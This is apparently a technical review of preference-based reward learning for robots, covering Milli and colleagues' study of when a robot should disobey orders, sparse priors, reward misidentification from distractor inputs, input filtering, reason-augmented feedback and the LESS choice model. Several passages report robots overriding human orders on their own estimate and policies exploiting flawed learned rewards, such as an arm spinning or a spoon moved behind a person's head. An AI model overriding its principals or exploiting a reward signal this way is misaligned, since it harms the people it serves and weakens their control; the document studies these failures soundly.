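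Each action has ten features, with values drawn independently each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The person's weights come from the same distribution and stay fixed throughout the game. The person follows the Boltzmann model with a parameter of 2. Milli and colleagues divide the reward by this parameter, so it corresponds to a β of 0.5 here.

They measure two things. The autonomy advantage is the expected extra reward from letting the robot decide, and obedience is the probability that it does as it is told:

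Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

O = P(robot's action = ordered action)

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a robot must sometimes disobey to gain an advantage. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's estimate converges on the true weights, its advantage approaches the maximum possible, which is the average difference in reward between the best action and the one the person orders. By then the robot follows only optimal orders. The result held in their simulation for a maximum-likelihood robot with the right ten features, which gained more reward than a blindly obedient robot and became less obedient as it learned.

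Milli and colleagues then changed the robot's feature list. With irrelevant features added, the advantage stayed positive and still converged to the maximum, and the robot was more obedient than with the correct list. With features missing, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and the advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have done better with a robot that just followed orders. They conclude that a designer who is unsure should include too many features rather than too few.

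Geometry explains the difference in obedience. A robot that maximises a weighted sum can follow an order only if some choice of weights makes the ordered action best. In an example from Milli and colleagues, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action the unique best, so if the person orders it because of something the robot's features don't capture, the robot will never learn to comply. With a single feature, only two of the ten actions can be best, the one with the highest value and the one with the lowest. With nine or more features in general position, each of the ten actions is best under some choice of weights.

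Extra features therefore make a robot more obedient partly because they let it fit any orders, including mistaken ones. Overfitting is safe in this game because the person gives an order in every round, and a robot that has fitted the orders too closely tends to do what it was told. A robot arm that learns from twenty comparisons and then carries coffee by itself has no order to follow, so its spurious weights directly affect which trajectory it chooses.

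### A check on the first order

Milli and colleagues use the same geometry to detect missing features. They prove that a maximum-likelihood robot, given a generous limit on the size of its weights, will obey the first order it receives whenever any weights can explain that order. To test its features, the robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it seen no other orders. If the fraction it would have obeyed isn't close to one, the robot assumes that its feature list is wrong and keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate.

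In simulation, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing. The check requires the robot to use maximum likelihood. A robot that uses the posterior mean may disobey a first order that its features can explain, because of its prior, so disobedience would not indicate a missing feature.

The check works best when the robot has far fewer features than actions. With ten actions and nine of the ten true features, the robot could explain every order, so the check would not detect the missing feature. Irrelevant features can also hide missing ones. A robot with five of the ten true features and five irrelevant ones would still have ten features, so it would pass the check every time despite lacking half of what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues tested extra and missing features separately, but a real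 list could easily have both faults.

### How far the advice to add features reaches

The advice is sound for the case tested, but some of the test conditions favour extra features. The feature values are independent, so the variance inflation factor is 1 and no irrelevant feature varies systematically with a relevant one, as an apple beside the laptop could. Every feature has the same range throughout the game, so none can vary by 1 during learning and by 100 later. The robot picks from ten random actions, which gives it far less opportunity to exploit a faulty weight than planning over a continuum of trajectories would.

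Independence between features also makes missing features seem less harmful, because omitting one only shrinks the robot's other weights and doesn't make them absorb its effect. The robot still did badly because the person's orders reflected features missing from its list. If features were correlated, a robot with missing features could do even worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the effects of missing and irrelevant features compare when features are correlated.

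The convergence result also requires enough data to identify the weights, and it does not establish how fast the robot learns them. If two features always vary together, the weights cannot be identified, however long the game lasts. A longer feature list is probably better for a robot that will get thousands of orders in varied scenes, but the drawback of each extra feature is much harder to dismiss for one that will get twenty answers about a single kitchen table.

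### What sparse priors can repair

If the designer expects most features on a long list to be irrelevant, the robot can build that expectation into its estimate. A sparse prior gives more probability to weight vectors in which many weights are zero or close to it. A common way to do this, known from linear regression as the lasso, is to add an ℓ₁ penalty to the quantity that the robot minimises:

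−log-likelihood + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

The number λ sets how strongly the robot penalizes non-zero weights. A penalty on the squares of the weights also shrinks them, but rarely makes any exactly zero.

Yao and colleagues show that if only k of the d features matter, the ℓ₁ penalty can reduce the error from d/n to roughly k log(d)/n. With 100 features of which 5 matter, the numerator falls from 100 to about 23. For the coffee scene, where 4 of the 8 features are relevant, it goes from 8 to 8.3, which is no improvement. The formulas leave out constants, so these figures are only suggestive, but they imply that a sparse prior helps much less with a short hand-written list of features than with a long one. In simulations with 100 independent features, the penalty helped most when few features mattered and answers were scarce.

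Yao and colleagues also tested the method on people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. They used 2,048 numbers from an unchanged language model as features and learned only the weights on them. The penalty improved prediction accuracy by at least 3% and kept under 8% of the weights. That share grew from about 4.5% with 800 comparisons to about 7.5% with 3,200, so the penalty did not select one fixed set of features that people care about.

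*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) describes it as a belief that people care about only a few features. Its simulations used mushrooms with six features, of which one, three or all six affected the reward. The paper's more detailed kinds of feedback about features helped most when few features mattered, but the researchers generated the rewards themselves, so the simulations don't show whether people's preferences about robots are sparse.

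Losey and colleagues tested a related assumption, that each push is meant to change just one feature. Twelve participants corrected a real robot arm whose features included the cup's angle and its height above the table. When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time gave a better final reward than updating all of them together. When only the height weight was wrong, updating one at a time protected the angle weight, but the robot learned the height less well. The cup's angle mattered in these tasks, so the study shows how to avoid accidental changes rather than how to handle irrelevant features.

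### Where the penalty fails

The faster rate for the ℓ₁ penalty requires that the features not be too close to collinear. Selecting exactly the right features instead requires the irrepresentable condition. In plain terms, the correlation between relevant and irrelevant features must not be too large (*Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression*, 2008). Correlation among the irrelevant features does no harm, according to *Sparsistent Model Discovery* (2021), and the condition holds automatically when the irrelevant features are uncorrelated with the relevant ones, as they are in the game that Milli and colleagues used.

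The condition can fail at ordinary correlations. Suppose the person cares about laptop distance and body distance, which are uncorrelated and both have positive weights. An apple lies between the laptop and the person, and its distance has a correlation of 0.6 with each. If all three features have the same variance, one unit of weight on the apple has roughly the same effect as 0.6 units on the laptop and 0.6 on the body. The robot can replace 1.2 units of penalised weight with 1, so in a linear model the penalty favours giving the apple some weight, however much data there is. The variance inflation factor for the apple is only 3.6, which most analysts would not find alarming.

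That false weight shrinks because the robot should lower λ as it collects more data. The estimate can approach the true weights while the list of selected features stays wrong. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows similarly, under weaker conditions, that the lasso keeps all the important features with high probability, along with some others. This result is useful for a robot but incomplete, because a small weight on a feature with a large range can still change the plan.

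When an irrelevant feature is nearly collinear with a relevant one, the condition may hold only barely. According to *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016), it is then hard to select the right features and keep the errors small at the same time. In the extreme case, where the apple is right beside the laptop, weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit equally well. The ℓ₁ penalty is the same for all three. A penalty on squared weights favors (1, 1), which is wrong, and a penalty on the number of non-zero weights is tied between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so none of these penalties singles out the laptop.

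The adaptive lasso and SCAD, two of the better-known refinements of the lasso, also need fairly weak correlations between relevant and irrelevant features, according to *Semi-standard partial covariance variable selection when irrepresentable conditions fail* (2017). The paper proposes an alternative that uses correlations among the irrelevant features, so it doesn't help when there is only one. Automatic feature selection from behaviour faces the same ambiguity.

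A strong sparse prior can make matters worse. If it keeps the apple feature and drops the laptop feature, the robot in effect has a missing feature and will protect the apple wherever someone puts it. To separate the two, the robot needs either a prior that encodes something about laptops and apples or a comparison in which they are apart. Merker and colleagues use both approaches. Once the robot has detected which features the teaching left unclear, they adjust its prior and direct the person's attention to those features in later comparisons.

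## Irrelevant inputs in neural reward models

A neural network can learn a reward function from preferences without hand-written feature formulas. It takes in raw measurements, such as joint angles and positions, and learns how to combine them. The designer still chooses the measurements, and some may have no effect on the person's reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how such inputs affect the robot's behaviour. They found that a learned reward can predict held-out preferences with high accuracy and still produce terrible behaviour when a robot optimises it, a failure they call reward misidentification.

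### Three simulated tasks

In the Reacher task, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward falls as the fingertip gets farther from the target and as the arm uses more torque. The network receives 13 numbers, and only five affect that reward: the three coordinates of the gap between fingertip and target, and the two torques. The other eight, which Tien and colleagues call distractors, describe the joint angles, angular velocities and target position. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Slightly more than half of the inputs in these two tasks are distractors.

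Tien and colleagues generated preferences without human participants. They trained an expert policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the true reward, then replaced 0 to 100% of its actions with random ones to produce 324 trajectories of varying quality. They compared every pair and always labeled the trajectory with the higher true reward as preferred, which gave 52,326 preferences.

The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Tien and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry model and stopped once its validation error had not fallen for ten epochs. They then used reinforcement learning for a million steps to train the robot's policy on the learned reward.

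Poor behaviour at the end of this process could have several causes, so Tien and colleagues tested for misidentification in two steps. The first measured the network's accuracy on 1,770 comparisons among 60 new trajectories, where high accuracy shows that it can predict preferences. They then trained another policy on the true reward and scored both policies under both rewards. If the policy with the lower true reward scores higher under the learned reward, the reinforcement learning algorithm has successfully optimised the reward it was given, and the learned reward is at fault.

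### High accuracy and poor behaviour

With all 52,326 preferences and averages over three runs, the results were:

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks, the worse policy scored higher under the learned reward. On Reacher, the failing policy had a learned reward of 45.0 and a true reward of −42.7, while the good policy had a learned reward of 3.4 and a true reward of −5.6.

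More data helped only in some cases. When the number of preferences increased from 780 to 52,326, success on Feeding rose from 0.057 to 0.603, but success on Itch Scratching rose only from 0 to 0.013. On Reacher, the robot reached the target slightly more often, with success rising from 0.040 to 0.100, but it behaved much worse overall, with average true reward falling from −13.3 to −42.7. Test accuracy improved from 0.939 to 0.966 over the same range.

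HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was an exception. With 780 preferences its reward was misidentified in the same way, but with 7,140 the learned reward scored the two policies about equally, and with 52,326 it correctly scored the good one higher. The policy trained on this reward still ran badly, which Tien and colleagues attribute mostly to the reinforcement learning step. They think the reward improved because the task is simple, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward velocity, which is one of the network's inputs.

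### Why the arm learned to spin

On Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, high velocity and high reward occurred together slightly more often than by chance, and the network had learned a small positive slope for angular velocity. This slope barely affected its predictions on the training trajectories. But a spinning arm reaches very high angular velocities, so the small slope produced a large false reward, as a small false weight can in a weighted sum.

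Besides the error in the velocity slope, the learned reward increased with the gap between fingertip and target along one axis, and it rewarded one of the two torques it should have penalised. It still correctly gave a lower score to a trajectory in which the arm merely folded than to one in which it reached the target. The training data included folded arms but none spinning at the speeds the policy later reached.

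To measure the effect of the distractors, Tien and colleagues removed them from Reacher a few at a time, using 7,140 preferences. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in, and removing all of them improved it drastically. This is one task with eight distractors, so the linear trend may not hold for other tasks. Test accuracy improved only slightly when the distractors were removed, so a designer choosing between input lists by accuracy would have seen little reason to prefer the shorter one. In some of their other experiments, higher validation accuracy went with worse behaviour.

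They also measured how far optimisation took the robot from its training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the preference data from those of the final policy, and used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence between the two distributions, summed over both directions. On Itch Scratching, removing the distractors reduced this sum from 18.7 to 8.6.

### A relevant input in the wrong form

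Removing distractors did not help on Feeding because the misleading input was one that the true reward uses. The network receives the position of the spoon relative to the mouth as a signed difference, which is negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward depends on the distance, which has no sign. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where increasing the signed difference reduces the distance.

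If a reward equals minus the distance from the spoon to the mouth in centimetres, a spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth scores −20 and one 5 cm in front scores −5. A faulty reward equal to the signed difference, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it, gives the same scores. At a point 10 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward is −10 but the faulty one is +10, which is higher than the score for reaching the mouth. Comparisons between approaches from the front cannot distinguish the two rewards. The robot in the experiment moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

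This mistake is the neural counterpart of a badly written feature formula. A designer could have prevented it by supplying the distance itself, but would have needed to know in advance which form of the measurement people care about. The robot in Itch Scratching made the same mistake with a signed difference. Its reward also favoured movement in two of the arm's joints, so the robot turned the last section of the arm in circles while trying to keep the tool near the itch.

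### A hidden input and a hand-written one

Tien and colleagues also tested the opposite fault, a missing feature. When they removed the food information from the reward network's input in Feeding, success fell from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. The network had put too much weight on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which was still among its inputs. It had also put some weight on a joint angle and two components of the action that should not have mattered.

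A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The robot therefore didn't need that information to feed someone, though it did need it to learn the reward. The success rate with full information was 0.973, compared with 0.603 in the main results. Feeding results therefore vary a lot between set-ups, and only comparisons within the same experiment are reliable.

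The missing input was also easier to detect from the training data than most of the other faults. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. On the training states, the learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.684 with the food hidden and 0.165 with it visible. This check requires the true reward, which nobody has outside a simulation.

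The Itch Scratching results show that a network may fail to learn a usable reward even when it has all the relevant inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network had every measurement needed to check these conditions, including those from the previous moment. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing distractors all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Adding a single hand-written input, "scratched", which indicates whether a valid scratch has just happened, improved performance drastically. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory and so misses a condition that combines many inputs. Their indicator closely matches a term in the true reward, though, so the result demonstrates the value of the right feature but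 is less informative about how a designer would come up with it.

### Larger networks, noisy answers and two failed repairs

Using a larger network did not reliably help. Results improved steadily with network size only for Feeding with the largest dataset. In one comparison, a network with three layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward than the standard network on the training states (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but farther from it on the states the robot visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

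Errors in the preferences made performance worse. It dropped sharply with a simulated Boltzmann chooser, even though fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong and test accuracy stayed high. Errors and distractors together caused a large drop in performance. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse behaviour than models trained on less data with an accuracy of 0.985.

Tien and colleagues tried two repairs. The first penalised the robot for behaviour that differed from the training data, using the same classifier they had used to measure the divergence. Performance got even worse, because the robot learned to exploit the classifier's errors too.

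The other repair Tien and colleagues tried was to collect new preferences about what the robot was doing. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and trained the reward and the policy a little further. Test error was still very low, and the robot still behaved poorly. This is surprising, because the new comparisons should have included the behaviour that the original data lacked. But Tien and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, so it is weak evidence against collecting data this way.

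### Why extra features were safe in one study and harmful in another

Milli and colleagues advised designers to include too many features rather than too few, but on Reacher each added distractor tended to do harm. Both can be right, because the experiments differ in ways that affect how harmful an irrelevant feature can be.

The features in the game that Milli and colleagues used are independent, so an irrelevant one can correlate with reward only by chance, and the correlation fades as the robot sees more orders. On Reacher, velocity and reward both depend on how the same arm moves, so the correlation persists as more trajectories of the same kind are added. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state a condition, latent positivity, for separating the effects of such features: every combination of feature values must have some chance of appearing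 in the data. They write about language models, but the condition applies equally to Reacher.

The robot on Reacher had also seen less than its 52,326 preferences suggest. They all came from the same 324 trajectories, so they ranked those in great detail but gave no direct evidence about any others. In the game, by contrast, the robot learns from the same distribution of actions that it later chooses from.

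The type of reward model also matters. On Reacher, the network has about 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about ten weights in the game. If the true reward is linear and the features vary enough, a weighted sum that matches the true reward on the training data matches it everywhere, but a network can match it on every training state and still be wrong elsewhere. Flexibility is only part of the explanation, however, because a weighted sum could also have rewarded spinning, and one built on signed differences could not have represented the correct reward for Feeding.

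Optimisation pressure probably explains much of the remaining difference. Among the ten actions in a round of the game, the highest value of any one feature is on average only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A false weight of 0.05 would therefore add less than 0.1 to the score of the chosen action, even if the robot chose the action with the highest value of that feature. By contrast, a million steps of reinforcement learning could raise velocity far beyond any value in the training data.

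*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2024) later separated some of these factors by keeping the neural network and the reinforcement learning but making the irrelevant inputs independent random noise. The main test used a simulated running robot with 17 real inputs and a simulated teacher that answered 1,000 comparisons. PEBBLE, a standard algorithm, got an average true reward of 765 without noise inputs, 678 when half of the inputs were noise, and 238 when 90% were. Doubling the number of inputs with noise lowered the reward by about 11%, which suggests that a moderate number of independent irrelevant inputs does fairly little harm even to a network.

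With 90% noise, increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 raised the result only from 176 to 277. The networks that choose the robot's actions also received the noise, so this small gain does not show that extra data cannot overcome independent noise when learning the reward. When Muslimani and colleagues filtered only the reward model's inputs, the result with 1,000 comparisons was 265. Filtering only the policy's inputs gave 327, and filtering both gave 385. Much of the damage therefore came from learning to act rather than learning the reward. The robot also had no control over the noise, so it could not raise its learned reward by increasing a noise input, as the spinning arm did with velocity.

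The advice to add features is therefore safer to follow when the features vary independently and the robot has few ways to push them beyond the training data. Joint velocities meet neither condition, and the same is true of many other measurements a robot takes of its own body.

### Filtering inputs automatically

R2N, the filter Muslimani and colleagues designed, changes which inputs the network is connected to. It first deletes 80% of the input connections at random. After every 100 updates, it removes the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number elsewhere, where they would affect the error most. Over time, the relevant inputs end up with more connections than the noise inputs.

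With 90% noise, an ℓ₁ penalty on the reward network gave a result of 240, hardly better than the 238 without any filter. R2N achieved 265 when it filtered only the reward model's inputs, but the difference from the ℓ₁ result is small relative to the variation between runs. R2N's higher result of 385 is a less fair comparison because R2N also filtered the policy's inputs in that case.

R2N did worse when the noise looked more like real data. Muslimani and colleagues drew the values of each noise input from the distribution of a real one and gave the robot 4,000 comparisons. R2N's result fell from 434 to 220, and PEBBLE's from 263 to 94. On a walking task with the same kind of noise, R2N had no advantage. These noise inputs were still independent of the reward, unlike the distractors on Reacher. On Reacher, a filter that keeps any input that helps predict preferences would probably have kept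 velocity.

### Asking people for their reasons

If the data cannot separate two features, the person may be able to say which one matters. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason to each comparison. In their main test, a simulated robot must handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube is always red in some tasks and always blue in others, so within each task colour predicts the preference as well as size does. They then swap the colours and check whether the learned reward still favours the larger cube.

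Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a trajectory as a vector φ and the task description as a vector θ, and the reward is φ · θ. A language model turns the reason, "the cube is larger", into another vector ψ. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Suppose ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1), and the preferred trajectory has φ = (2, 3) while the other has φ = (1, 1). The preferred trajectory earns 3 more units of reward: 1 from the part along ψ, which matches the reason, and 2 from the remainder, which might represent colour. Training pushes the difference in the remainder towards zero and requires the part along ψ to account for the preference. A looser version only encourages the part along ψ to make a larger difference than the remainder, which suits comparisons where the trajectories differ in several legitimate ways.

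The table below shows accuracy after the colour swap when the robot learned from camera images. The reasons are from the stricter version, and the last two columns come from training on four tasks together in rows where this applies.

| Training | Pick, two tasks | Pick, four tasks | Pull, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, no reasons | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.053 |
| Tasks together, no reasons | 0.167 | 0.533 | 0.587 |
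| Tasks together, with reasons | 0.707 | 0.960 | 0.980 |

At an accuracy of 0.053, the model favoured the wrong cube about 95% of the time, so it had learned almost perfectly to choose by colour. Combining four tasks, in which the larger cube is sometimes red and sometimes blue, improved coverage and raised accuracy on Pull from 0.053 to 0.587 without any reasons. Adding reasons accounted for the rest of the improvement.

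The advantage was smaller and less consistent when the robot received the cubes' size, colour and position as numbers. Reasons raised accuracy on Pick from 0.600 to 0.820 with two tasks, but lowered accuracy on Pull from 0.907 to 0.860 with four tasks.

The method does not need a reason for every answer. In the two-task version with numerical inputs, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons produced an accuracy of 0.783 on Pick. Reasons also made extra comparisons more useful. As comparisons per task increased from 200 to 2,000, accuracy rose from 0.733 to 0.913 with reasons and from 0.573 to 0.693 without them.

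However, Hwang and colleagues generated all the reasons automatically, and in the cube tasks the reason always named the true cause. Real people may give vague or mistaken reasons, or leave out something they haven't noticed. The task description also mentioned "the larger cube", although the models without reasons received the same description and still relied on colour. All the experiments were in simulation, and the policies learned from fixed collections of recorded trajectories, so they probably had less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward than a policy trained through a million steps of trial and error on Reacher.

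Language can also be used earlier in the process, to tell the robot which inputs to ignore. For reward models used to train language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate what should determine the reward from attributes such as a reply's length and style.

### Newer reward models and visual changes

Tien and colleagues trained small networks from scratch. Some newer robots use vision-language models, pretrained on extensive image and text data, to score their behaviour. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on recordings of real robots and found large, uneven gaps in how well they generalised to different robots and scenes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that such models can give contradictory rewards to the same trajectory when the wording changes, so a paraphrase can act as an irrelevant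 input.

Newer results on the value of accuracy are more encouraging. *RoboReward* found that more accurate reward models led to better reinforcement learning, both in simulation and on real robots. In one set of simulated tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between policy success and accuracy outside the training distribution. These results may differ from those on Reacher because of the test data. Tien and colleagues drew their test and training trajectories from the same process, so a reward that relied on velocity could still score well. Comparisons from new scenes, or with the colours swapped, are more likely to reveal this kind of reliance.

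Robustness to irrelevant inputs can also reduce performance in familiar conditions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tests policies rather than rewards, after changes to scene features such as the background and lighting. Its method succeeded in 69.1% of these trials, 11.4 percentage points more than the strongest existing method. Without those changes, the existing method did better, with a success rate of about 95% compared with 82%.

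## How features decide which choices count as similar

A feature can change what a robot learns from a demonstration even when its weight in the reward is zero, because robots can use features to judge which trajectories are similar as well as to score them. If a person carries a cup to the left of an obstacle, the robot's model has to count the rejected routes to the right as one alternative, many, or something in between.

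### The duplicates problem

The Boltzmann model counts every trajectory separately. If a left route and a right route are equally good, each has a probability of 0.5. Adding two slight variations of the right route makes four equally good options with a probability of 0.25 each. This halves the predicted chance of going left, although the person has hardly gained a new choice.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that this example is typical of robotics. A robot's trajectories form a continuum, so every route has countless variations, but some can vary more than others. A route that squeezes between two obstacles, or takes the arm close to its joint limits, leaves little room for variation.

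The problem comes from a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. It gives each option o a positive value v(o), which measures how desirable it is:

P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o′)

Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann model when v(o) is set to exp(β R(o)). Under Luce's rule, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on their own values, so no third option can change it. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, where "irrelevant" describes the other options, not features. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this property among the Boltzmann model's appealing ones.

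The property is much less appealing when some of the options are near-copies of each other, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version of his example with a train and three buses of different colours. A traveller who doesn't care about colour takes any one bus over the train 60% of the time, so Luce's rule would give each bus a value of 3 and the train a value of 2. With all three buses available, the train's share would fall to 2/11, or 18%. More plausibly, this traveller would still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%.

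### From Luce's rule to LESS

Gul and colleagues solve the problem by treating options as bundles of attributes. In their attribute rule, a person first picks an attribute and then picks an option that has it:

P(o) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(x′)] · [s(x, o) / Σ s(x, o′)]

The outer sum runs over the attributes x of option o. The value w(x) measures how desirable the attribute is, and s(x, o), usually 0 or 1, measures how strongly the option has it. The traveller picks "bus" with probability 0.6 and then one of the three buses at random, so each bus has the 20% probability given above.

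Options can also share some attributes and differ in others. In another example from Gul and colleagues, one airline flies to two destinations that a traveller likes equally, and a second airline flies only to the first. The traveller picks a destination and then an airline that goes there, so the larger airline's share is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, or ¾. If a third airline flies only to the second destination, the larger airline's share falls to ½. Luce's rule, fitted to the earlier choices, would predict 3/5.

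Bobu and colleagues adapted this rule to trajectories in two steps. They first took a trajectory's whole list of feature values as its single attribute. Trajectories with identical features then form one option and share its probability equally. But exact matches are rare in a continuous space, so the second step replaces the 0 or 1 with a similarity that falls off gradually as features differ:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

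s(ξ, ξ′) = exp(−‖Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²)

The sum covers all available trajectories ξ′, including ξ itself, and measures how dense they are around ξ in feature space. The model divides exponentiated reward by this density. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar. Bobu and colleagues call the model LESS, for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections.

Transport researchers use a similar correction because plain logit models give unrealistic probabilities to routes that share roads, as *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) notes. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) multiplies each route's exponentiated utility by a "path size", which is the fraction of the route's length left after dividing the length of each stretch of road by the number of routes that use it. If three routes share half their length, each has a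 path size of ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1, or 0.67. The e-bike model measures overlap on a map, but in LESS it depends on the feature list.

### One route on the left, three on the right

Suppose all four routes have the same reward. The left route has a similarity of 0 to the others, and every route has a similarity of 1 to itself. The table gives the probability of going left under LESS for three versions of the right-hand routes.

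| The three right routes | Density of left route | Density of each right route | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical features | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise similarity of 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Fully separated by an added feature | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, each right route has a density of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so its weight is ½. The left route's share is 1 / (1 + 3 × ½), or 0.40. In the last row, LESS gives the same answer as the Boltzmann model. The added feature can change LESS's answer without affecting the reward, since the four routes are equally good in all three rows.

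The difference between the models grows with the number of variations. With 100 right routes, the probability of going left falls to 0.01 under the Boltzmann model, but only to 0.34 under LESS with a pairwise similarity of 0.5.

The table assumes that the features separate left from right. If the person cares only about efficiency, and efficiency is the only feature, all four routes have identical features and a density of 4. LESS then gives the left route a probability of 0.25, just as the Boltzmann model does. To treat the right routes as a group, the robot needs a feature such as position, even if position has no effect on the reward. A designer who removed every feature with a weight of zero would also remove the information LESS needs to group these routes.

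LESS makes no difference for pairwise comparisons if density covers only the two trajectories being compared. Both then have the same density, 1 plus their similarity, so the densities cancel and leave the Bradley-Terry model. LESS does change how a robot interprets demonstrations, where the alternatives are all the trajectories the person could have chosen.

### Units, formulas and bandwidth

A reward weight can adjust to the units of its feature, but the similarity measure has no such weights. Suppose σ is 0.3 and two routes differ only in laptop distance, by 5 cm. Their similarity is 0.99 if distance is measured in metres (a difference of 0.05), but practically zero if it is measured in centimetres (a difference of 5). Changing σ could undo a switch from metres to centimetres only if every other feature changed scale by the same factor. One remedy is a separate bandwidth for each feature,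 which *A flexible method for estimating luminosity functions via Kernel Density Estimation* (2022) uses for the redshift and luminosity of astronomical objects.

A feature's formula also affects similarity. If the laptop feature is a penalty that stops at a set radius, all routes that stay outside the radius have the same value, and LESS treats them as near-duplicates unless another feature separates them. If the feature were horizontal distance from the laptop, the same routes would have a range of values.

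Bobu and colleagues choose σ automatically from a sample of trajectories. They restore a constant that cancels in the choice probabilities and look for the σ that maximises

Σ log Σ (1 / (σ√(2π))) exp(−‖Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²)

where the outer sum runs over the sampled ξ and the inner sum over the sampled ξ′. As printed, this formula has no maximum. The inner sum includes the case where ξ′ is ξ, which contributes 1/(σ√(2π)). That term is about 40 when σ is 0.01 and about 4,000 when σ is 0.0001, and it keeps growing as σ approaches zero.

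The standard statistical solution to this problem is to leave each point out when estimating the density at that point, as *Kernel Estimator and Bandwidth Selection for Density and its Derivatives* (2020) describes. *Kernel Density Estimation-Based Markov Models with Hidden State* (2018) explains that this stops points from "explaining themselves". This method can fail when values repeat exactly, so the luminosity paper leaves out more than one point. In a symmetric grid world, every route could have a mirror image with the same features, and the maximum would disappear again.

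*LESS is More* mentions neither leaving points out nor a lower limit on σ, so the printed formula isn't enough to reproduce its results. A program that implemented the formula literally would pick the smallest σ in its search range. If that value were tiny, LESS would match the Boltzmann model except for trajectories with exactly equal features. The two models gave clearly different results on a real robot arm, where exact ties are unlikely, so the actual program probably did something else. The formula also uses the normalising constant for a single feature. A probability density over three features would need the cube of that constant, and using the single-feature version favours a larger σ.

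Leaving each point out gives the formula a sensible maximum but doesn't make the estimate reliable. According to *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics* (2012), bandwidths chosen by cross-validation vary a lot and are usually too small. In LESS, a bandwidth that is too small moves the predictions towards the Boltzmann model. More fundamentally, the formula finds the σ that best describes the robot's sample of trajectories, and that σ may not match what people consider similar. Gul and colleagues, by contrast, insist that attributes are subjective and that researchers must derive them from people's choices.

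### What people chose in the online study

Bobu and colleagues tested the left-right example on 80 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and were asked to choose a short path from start to goal that avoided the obstacle. The control group had one good path on each side. The other group had the same left path and three good paths on the right, all with the same length, colour and number of turns. Both groups could also choose a longer path through the obstacle, which served as an attention check. Three people failed it and were excluded.

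The control group measured whether people already preferred one side. In that group, 47.5% went left, so the left path was worth 0.90 times as much as a right path (0.475/0.525). With three right paths, the Boltzmann model predicts that 0.90/(0.90 + 3), or 23%, will go left. For LESS, Bobu and colleagues assigned the left path a density of 1 and each right path a density of 3, which leaves the prediction at 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% of 37 people went left. This differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

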